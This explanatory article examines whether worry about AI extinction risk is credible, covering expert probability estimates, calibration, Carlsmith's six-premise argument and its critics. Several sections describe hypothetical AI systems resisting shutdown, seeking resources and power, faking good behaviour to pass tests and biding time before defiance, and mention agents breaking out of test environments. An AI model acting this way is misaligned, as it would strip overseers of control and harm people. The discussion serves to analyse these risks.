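# Is concern about superhuman AI a doomsday belief, and how credible are expert estimates of extinction risk?

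## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Some of the best-known researchers in the field think this is a serious prospect for the coming decades, while others who have won the same prizes think it is close to absurd. Part of the dispute is technical and concerns what more powerful systems could do. The rest is about whether the people who are worried reached their view by reasoning or hold something closer to a religious belief that the end is coming.

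I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 of a coming "singularity", took up the argument and predicted that such machines would build still smarter successors at ever shorter intervals. Klainerman (2026) tells this history as a sceptic in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable systems, also signed it.

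### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, argues that an AI system pursuing a goal people give it may derive subgoals that lead it to try to get rid of people, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, compares the present course to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares go furthest, in a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is conditional. As International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) explains, they argue that everyone will die if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods.

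The worry is also common inside the companies. In September 2026, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. He wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a second post, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026), he added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He fears what may come out of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

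Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI already does harm and poses many real risks. But he argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to show how that leads to the death of every person alive, and he has never seen anyone do this well. Klainerman, a mathematician, objects to an earlier step in the argument, because he thinks present systems come nowhere near self-sustaining improvement.

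The mathematician Timothy Gowers stands between the camps. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes joining the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be.

The worried side includes researchers, forecasters, funders and campaigners who work on the problem, and they can fairly be called the "AI risk community". Opponents often call them "doomers". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, remarks that the online debate had begun to turn tribal, with the two sides calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists".

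### What the numbers are numbers of

Superhuman AI, which many speakers call superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of human control over the future that is equally permanent and severe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential catastrophes from lesser ones by whether humanity can ever recover its potential. Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, since people might survive a permanent loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon.

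In forecasting studies, a global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10%, but they count people affected rather than people killed, which is a much looser test.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give it with no date and no definition.

An invented forecaster shows how much hangs on the choice of event. She is thinking about the years up to 2100. She gives 2% to AI killing everyone within a year or so. She gives another 8% to a future in which people survive, with no mass death, but lose control for good. And she gives 4% to a disaster, say a pandemic that somebody engineers with AI's help, which kills a fifth of humanity and from which the rest recover. Her answers are then:

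- extinction: 2%
- extinction or permanent disempowerment: 2% + 8% = 10%
- death of more than 10% of people: 2% + 4% = 6%

She has not changed her mind between questions, and a journalist could honestly report her P(doom) as 2% or as 10%.

Real forecasters' estimates show the same gap. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study with 89 superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments. They gave a 2.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, more than five times the 0.38% chance they gave that it causes extinction.

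The deadline matters about as much. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which automated forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Deadlines can also change when estimates are reported. The Irish Times presented Hubinger's figure as a more than 10% chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup, in 2030, when he had said within a decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, which suggests an even smaller figure.

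### Individual estimates

Hinton gave his figure in a television interview, when the presenter repeated Hubinger's claim, with the same event and ten-year limit, and asked whether he agreed. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported. A month later he told the Guardian 10% to 20% over the next few decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the interview. Read literally, the two answers imply that at least half of the risk over several decades falls in the first decade, but Hinton does not seem to want them read that way. He told the Guardian that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious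 could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that we all die at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but says he claims no precision. In remarks carried in Russian by Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he explained that some years ago he settled on a range of 10% to 90% and felt unable to narrow it, and that he later decided the honest thing was to state the middle. His 50% therefore expresses ignorance rather than the output of a model.

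| Person | Date | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | October 2026; paraphrase from 2025 | No number of his own (Forlini); "effectively zero" in Field's paraphrase | AI wipes out humanity (Forlini); existential catastrophe (Field) | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" (NDTV Profit) | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% (DoNews) | Human extinction from AI | Next few decades |
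| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% (CBS News) | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | About 50% (Irving) | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date for the deaths; actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide the outcome |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Cited in 2025 | 99% (Field) | AI-caused existential catastrophe | None |

The two most extreme estimates in the table, LeCun's and Yampolskiy's, are also the vaguest. Neither has a date, and both percentages are second-hand. The "zero concerns" in the headline of LeCun's interview referred, in the text, to recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments. Other estimates are also often given as bare figures. Shapira's headline, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, gives the researcher Alex Turner's number without naming an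 event or a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim about what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person can accept that claim and still think that nobody will build it. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, a 40% chance that it is built by 2040, and no chance of catastrophe by any other route. Their unconditional estimate for 2040 is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. The 90% is not directly comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because the two figures are answers to different questions.

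Even allowing for all this, a real disagreement remains. Hubinger and Marcus are both talking about human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objects that Hinton's number is based on neither science nor research. People also disagree about whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on such an event.

### Why people believe it, and whether it is true

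Coxon insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt, and Hubinger used the word "earnestly", both in response to a charge of insincerity. But a sincere person can still be wrong. Marcus accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but sees less reason to credit those people with broad expertise about how the world works beyond their technical field.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by what caused people to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, which is a poor way to do research, but benzene is a ring. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. He may be right about the agenda, and that would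 help explain why they believe what they do, but it would have no bearing on how dangerous superhuman AI is. Dismissing LeCun's view because he has an AI company to run would be the same mistake.

Still, a belief's origin counts against it when the believer would have held it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Harford retells an example from the philosopher Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*. The court astrologer of Louis XI of France predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. The king decided to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. He had every reason to say this whatever the stars showed, so his answer gave Louis no evidence about either date. A successful debunking argument removes a piece of evidence for a belief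 but does not show that the belief is false.

Most real cases are matters of degree, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the degrees work. Say a reader starts with a 10% probability that superhuman AI would end in catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that a well-informed group is alarmed. If the danger were real, such a group would be alarmed with probability 80%. What matters is how probable its alarm would be if there were no danger:

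- At 20%, alarm is four times as likely if the danger is real. The odds become 4 to 9, and her probability rises to 31%.
- At 60%, because friends, funding and careers push people the same way regardless, her probability rises only to 13%.
- At 80%, the alarm tells her nothing, and she stays at 10%.

Her estimate would fall below 10% only if the group were more easily alarmed by a safe technology than by a dangerous one, which would be an odd thing to argue.

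Showing that people have a motive to worry about AI risk is not enough to debunk their concern. A volcanologist has a professional interest in dangerous volcanoes, but her seismometers would still show her if a volcano were quiet. It would be more useful to find out whether the AI risk community has a similar check, one that would lead its members to worry less if the danger were smaller.

The same test applies to people who are not worried. Gowers admits that he resisted thinking about the subject because he feared it would give him moral duties he didn't want. He had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and keep eating meat. He would have been about as calm whether the danger was great or nonexistent, so his earlier calm was poor evidence of safety.

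Debunking is also limited. It weakens the inference from "these people believe it" to "it is probably true", but if the same people give an argument, anyone can check its premises without trusting them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Trust in a forecaster can also rest on a track record. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, noticed early that many pundits make forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Two ways of scoring the results appear throughout the evidence about AI.

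Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about thirty of them.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, boils a whole record down to one number. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of those squares. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are three forecasters over ten days, on two of which it rained:

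| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 90% on the two wet days, 10% on the eight dry ones | (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 | 0.01 |
| 60% every day | (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 | 0.32 |

The forecaster who said 20% every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on a fifth of the days, but she could not tell wet days from dry ones. The forecaster who could tell them apart has by far the best score, although her calibration is slightly off because it rained on all the days she gave a 90% chance of rain. The forecaster who said 60% every day scored worse than he would have by saying 50%.

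This method is hard to apply to rare events. Suppose one person gives 10% to some disaster, another gives 0.38%, and it does not happen. Their scores are 0.01 and about 0.00001. Both look excellent, and it takes dozens of similar questions to show whose estimates were closer to the truth. Human extinction is a single question, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, those that kill at least a thousand people, because people can observe whether they happen and might learn something about the larger risk from them.

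## The argument for catastrophe, step by step, and the objections to each step

Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so the credibility of the estimates depends heavily on the argument behind them. The argument is that people will probably be able to build AI much more capable than themselves, and they have strong reasons to do so. Its goals may not be the ones its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so the AI would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. People might try to stop it and fail, and a bad enough failure would leave them no chance to try again.

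The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided this argument into six premises and put a probability on each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and now works at Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They plan by using a model of the world to make plans and carry them out, and they are strategically aware if that model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. This is a lower bar than superhuman AI, because an APS system could be worse than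 people at plenty of other intellectual work.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises, with funding from Carlsmith's employer. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied down the column.

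| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
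| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith first put the total at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He would add a percentage point or two to the original figure for scenarios in which one of the premises is false but AI systems take power anyway. The total excludes scenarios in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

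He holds the number loosely. When he fed in low and high values for the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. It doesn't take much to move it. Here is what happens when a reader keeps four of his original numbers and changes two:

- Use the superforecasters' answers on trillion-dollar damage and permanent loss of power: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25%.
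- Treat it as certain that people can build APS systems and will have strong incentives to: 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.
- Double the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, and the chance that the damage grows into permanent loss of power, to 80% each: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 21%.

None of these substitutions is outlandish, and the answers differ by a factor of more than eighty.

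The table also shows that the superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises. They give about twice his probability to a world in which APS systems arrive, people have strong reasons to build them, and safe ones are much harder to make. But they think it less likely that people would then let the failures grow. Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward their view, because their written arguments did not persuade him much and he was unsure how well skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions that take decades to resolve.

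### Whether a long chain pushes the answer down

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith concedes that his method is prone to it.

Part of the trouble is that a cautious forecaster's estimate depends on which list she starts from. Suppose she won't go above 80% on anything. If she starts from six premises that must all be true for catastrophe to happen, she will put the risk at 26% at most, however strong the case for each. If she starts from six things that must all go right for people to keep control, she will put the chance of a good outcome at 26% at most, which makes the risk at least 74%.

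A subtler error is to estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to make safe. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a probability of 80%, and if it is easy, each has a probability of 10%. The average for each step is 45%, and a forecaster who multiplies the three averages gets 9%. The correct answer is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.1³, which is about 26%. Once she assumes that the first step has happened, she should strongly suspect that AI is hard to make safe and raise her estimates for the other steps. People find this adjustment difficult to make in their heads.

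The superforecasters' answers are consistent with such a bias. The probabilities they gave for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, five times as high. This gap is only suggestive, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' overall estimates.

Carlsmith replies that the same steps are implicit in a short argument. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a person who forecasts the conclusion directly can forget that. He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't put much weight on this check because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

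Carlsmith also restated the premises in terms of people being safe, and arrived at a probability of about 95%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had found that figure hard to accept, because it means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. But Carlsmith also felt that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. So the chain of premises may well understate the risk he believes in, perhaps severalfold, but that doesn't settle whether the beliefs behind it were too pessimistic or too optimistic.

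### Building it and putting it to use

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for the arrival of APS systems on forecasts of AI progress that he did not defend in the report. His main doubt about the incentives to build them was that companies might get the same work out of collections of narrow tools that don't plan ahead or understand their situation. That looks less likely now that leading companies compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

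Rivalry between states adds to the commercial pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 a US commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. A government that thinks its rival could gain lasting dominance has a reason to cut corners on safety. Rendall et al. also say that China does not yet seem bent on such a race, so some of this pressure may come from a mistaken belief about China's intentions.

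Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the step from building a powerful system to putting it in charge of anything. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to be limited by how fast people and institutions can change, and to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. If they are right, people would wait many years before letting an AI system run a power grid, even if it could, and would learn a lot about the system in the meantime.

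Slow diffusion protects people less if the most capable systems are first used inside the companies that make them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. A company that uses its own AI to do research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers to adopt it. But an AI confined to that role has access to code and computers and to rather little of the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is therefore still a reason to expect a delay between capability and power, and much depends on how long that delay lasts and what people do with it.

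### Goals that nobody intended

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when the system competently does something unintended because of a problem with its objectives. This is like an employee stealing from the company, since the employee succeeds at something the company doesn't want. An employee who gives a bad presentation is merely failing at the job, so the AI equivalent of that wouldn't count as misalignment.

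It could arise because developers train a system until it scores well on behaviour they can measure. They do not write the objectives that produce this behaviour, and they do not directly control or understand them. The system might therefore behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere.

Carlsmith still gave only 40% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look fine. In practice, a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and its owners have some control over those. Ordinary testing would expose many faults before release, and companies have reason to fear liability and public anger. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be better behaved than it is, but Carlsmith regards that as a fairly specific pattern. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain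 from release, and avoid detection by people looking for this pretense.

### Why power helps with most goals

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that manages an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This would harm the other town, but it would be a different kind of problem if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

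The claim that connects the harmless kind of flaw to the dangerous kind is instrumental convergence. It holds that a wide range of final goals give a capable planner reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Carlsmith takes a list of these from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who followed the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro:

- continuing to exist, since a system that no longer runs cannot pursue its goal
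- keeping its present goal, since a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one
- becoming better at thinking
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

No hatred of people comes into it. The grid system would resist shutdown for the sake of the electricity.

Carlsmith's example from a real system is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in a room with blocks. The seekers then learned to fetch a ramp and climb over, after which the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Training produced players that took control of the objects because doing so was useful. The experiment is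 a good illustration but weak evidence about planning, since the players may have picked up these habits by trial and error in a game where little besides ramps and blocks mattered.

Instrumental convergence is also a claim about what usually happens, and it could be false of the systems people build. Training will presumably punish any visible grab for power, and it might produce a system that has some bad goals but never considers seizing power. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible and says it would be great news. But he worries that such a system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and then ignore that fact every time.

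He also considers the objection that people are intelligent planners, yet most are not trying to take over the world. But people live among others of roughly equal power who punish attempts at domination, and those who have escaped such limits have not always behaved well. How an AI system would behave without those limits depends on what it learned in training.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks this part of Carlsmith's argument into claims that observation could support or undermine. The claims are that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of those will seek power to achieve them. Incidents with AI agents have since begun to provide evidence on these claims, which rested mostly on reasoning in 2021.

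### Whether people would fail to correct it

The trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise is, on estimates he cites, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of what Covid-19 cost the United States. People recovered from both. The next premise, in which nearly everyone is permanently disempowered, is a much bigger step than it looks in the table.

Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, which he calls warning shots, and he expects people to react to them. Companies might recall products and change their safety practices, and governments might pass laws or ban certain systems outright. He points out that people have held back from technologies before. Accidents slowed the growth of nuclear power in some countries, and nobody clones humans, for reasons that are mainly ethical. He still gives 40% to the failures growing into permanent loss of power, because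 he sees several ways in which correction could break down:

- AI capabilities could rise so fast that people have no time to learn from the early failures.
- Safe methods could cost more or work less well than risky ones, in which case careful developers would fall behind careless ones.
- A misaligned system could behave well for years after its release and wait until open defiance was worth the risk.

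Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of an AI system without first settling what its goals are. Engineers already run dangerous machinery and untrusted software with monitoring, audits, circuit breakers and rules that give each program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to gradually become supervising AI. They also argue that people would not face a superintelligence unaided, because they will have AI tools of their own.

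This is a good answer to anyone who thinks control is hopeless, but it depends on operators using the safeguards. Carlsmith expects less responsible operators to deploy risky systems and put pressure on everyone else to keep up. Even good safeguards have to keep pace with AI capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses this as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), between AI systems' relevant capabilities and people's ability to monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if capabilities grow faster than control, so the speed of AI progress matters as much as the level it reaches. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, and a widening gap need not end in disaster if the safeguards began with plenty of margin.

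### Whether AI could speed up its own improvement

The fastest scenarios depend on the loop that Good and Vinge imagined, in which AI builds better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe several such loops, in which AI could improve the software behind AI, the design of the chips it runs on, or the factories that make those chips. They think the important role of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of such a loop.

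A loop can exist without running away, as a simple model shows. Suppose that an AI system doubles in capability in 12 months, and that a system twice as capable does research twice as fast. Everything then depends on how much more research the next doubling takes:

- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 9 months and the one after that under 7. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into the first four years.
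- If each takes twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months. Growth is steady and exponential.
- If each takes three times as much, the next doubling takes 18 months and the one after that 27. Progress slows down, even though AI is doing the research.

Even explosive growth must eventually hit a limit, because infinitely many doublings are physically impossible. The practical question is how far it gets before then.

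David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as the easy ones run out. He cites economists' research on computer chips, whose density doubled at a regular pace for decades only because the industry kept adding researchers. Each doubling eventually needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinking can at most double its speed. Rendall and colleagues, who take the idea of an explosion seriously, call Thorstad's paper possibly one of the two best pieces written against it.

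The obvious reply is that AI systems that do research could multiply far faster than human researchers, since anyone with enough computers can copy them, while the chip industry needed decades to find 18 times as many engineers. But both the copies and the experiments need computing power, which brings back the bottleneck. Given Thorstad's argument, the claim of a sudden intelligence explosion needs more evidence than I. J. Good's reasoning provides.

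Klainerman accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves, but he argues that improving components under human direction is a long way from a process that keeps going by itself. AlphaZero, for example, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it depends on. He compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but, after seventy years, cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what measurable target could have led an optimisation process to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

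The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that a list of impressive parts makes a working whole, but a less convincing reason to expect slow progress. A loop in which people still set the direction and machines do nearly all the work could be very fast, and much of the progress in AI has come from engineering and larger computers, without a new theory as important as evolution.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps programmers, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects alone. The researchers disagreed about the timing and about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

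These 25 are not a representative sample of the field. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and recruited another ten through contacts and recommendations. People who have written about an idea are more likely than others to find it important. So although the interviews are good evidence of how informed people think a loop might develop, they don't reliably show how many AI researchers expect one. No system had yet improved itself recursively when the paper was written, so the participants were reasoning about something they had not seen.

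Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He says he puts less weight on one than other writers do, and he thinks people could lose control of AI even if its capabilities grew gradually. Slower growth would mainly lower the chance that failures become too large to correct, which is the premise he and the superforecasters disagree about most.

### From disaster to extinction, or to permanent loss of control

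Besides extinction and permanent disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki consider a third outcome, irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a future worth having. Showing that AI could cause one of these outcomes does not show that it could cause the others.

Extinction needs the most explanation. A financial crash, a regional war or even the worst disaster in history would leave survivors, because people live in very different places and circumstances and some would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene would fail and why no group anywhere would survive.

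Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, looked for such an explanation in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examining nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. In each case, extinction would be hard to bring about because people are numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable. They concluded that an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and keep itself running after its human maintainers were gone. These requirements are demanding, but supporters of Carlsmith's argument would dispute the first, because an AI system pursuing a different goal might destroy the conditions people live in as a side effect.

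In a September 2026 CNN story republished by Scripps News, Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, said that knowing how to make a weapon is a long way from having one. Laboratory work depends on conditions and sequences that are easy to get wrong, and laws, police and controls on supplies already stop people who have the knowledge from using it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made a similar point about nuclear facilities, whose controls are not connected to the public internet. Thomas Larsen, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, answered that a sufficiently clever system could trick a person into doing the physical work. That is conceivable, but that person would face the same practical difficulties and risk being stopped by the police.

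These obstacles are mainly reasons to doubt extinction. They are much weaker reasons to doubt disempowerment, which is all that Carlsmith's fifth premise requires. He notes that a misaligned system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Their account has a gap, because a society that delegates a great deal may keep the ability to reverse its choices, and anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how that ability disappears. Still, someone could find Xing entirely convincing and worry about disempowerment, so an argument that AI won't kill everyone should lower an estimate of extinction risk by more than it lowers P(doom).

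The last premise is that permanently losing power to AI systems would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the probability of this at 95%, while the superforecasters put it at 40%. Some optimists hope that any sufficiently intelligent being would arrive at good values. Carlsmith doubts it, and gives the example of an AI system trained to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing rather than lead it to realise that it ought to win. Others might think that the AI systems could have good lives themselves, or share enough human values to create a decent world. Forecasting skill helps little with a question about what would be good, and Carlsmith says he is especially disinclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise.

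### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on how engineers make modern AI systems. They say engineers grow these systems more than design them, adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, so the resulting goals need not resemble the intended ones. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it was rich in energy. People then invented calorie-free sweeteners. That result would have been hard to predict from the process that produced the taste, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI's preferences to be at least as surprising.

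An AI of this kind would have a use for the world's matter and energy, and no reason to leave any for people. It would also be better than people at achieving its goals. Engineers could practise on weaker systems, but a mistake would be fatal the first time they tried their methods on one able to overpower everyone. Soares told CNN, in a story republished by Scripps News, that he literally means everyone would die, down to "the last human drawing the last breath", and that he thinks this is the most likely outcome.

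Their claim assumes that somebody builds the AI, so a fair comparison with Carlsmith's argument treats his premises about feasibility and incentives as certain. His original numbers for the other four premises, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, then give a risk of 9.9%. Those four would have to average above 97% to bring the risk to even 90%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but called that number much too low.

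Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on stronger claims than Carlsmith's in three places. In one, Carlsmith needs safe systems to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look acceptable, which he thinks is somewhat less likely than not. Yudkowsky and Soares need it to be nearly certain that present methods produce goals incompatible with human survival. The example of evolution makes that easier to imagine, but developers can plan ahead and test for the traits they want, however imperfectly, and evolution could do neither.

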